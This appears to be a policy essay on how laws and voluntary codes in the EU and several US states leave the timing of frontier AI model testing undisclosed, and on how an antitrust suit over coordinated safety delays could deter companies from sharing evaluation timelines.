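Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code calls for these evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice.

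California's SB 53 requires developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and send the summaries to a state office every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, including its release date. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

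None of these duties requires a company to tell the public when testing began and ended. California's summaries might let officials notice that staff had used a model for months before anyone assessed it, but rivals and customers would not see the summaries. A release date alone is of little use because it marks only the end of the period in which the company should have tested the model.

According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An auditor could, without testing any models, confirm that a company had followed its published safety framework. This may be why NPR, reporting on the September accord, found no law that mandates outside evaluations. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require leading AI companies to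 embed outside evaluators.

The federal government has its own framework for vetting models before release, but the public can't read it. Forlini (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Even if the framework asks for testing dates, a customer can't know whether a company supplied them or whether anyone checked them.

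### When visible cooperation looks like collusion

Companies that do let one another see their safety work may face a different legal problem under antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company formed from xAI and SpaceX. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

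The allegations do not establish that the companies broke the law, but the suit's concern is reasonable. An agreement to test every model for 90 days could protect the public, but it would also delay every company's products. A cartel restricts output similarly, and both kinds of agreement are easier to sustain when members can see who breaks them. Danish concrete producers seem to have used published prices to keep prices high. AI companies that shared their release schedules could use them to avoid competing.

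The risk of being sued may make companies less willing to show one another their evaluation timelines, even if they would win in court. It may also make them reluctant to say publicly that they delayed a model because their rivals had done the same. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the question will probably come up again.

A company could reduce this risk by sending its timeline to an auditor or regulator instead of its rivals. If a government also set a minimum testing period by law, the companies would not have to agree on one themselves, and a company that tested for the full period could expect its rivals to face the same rule.
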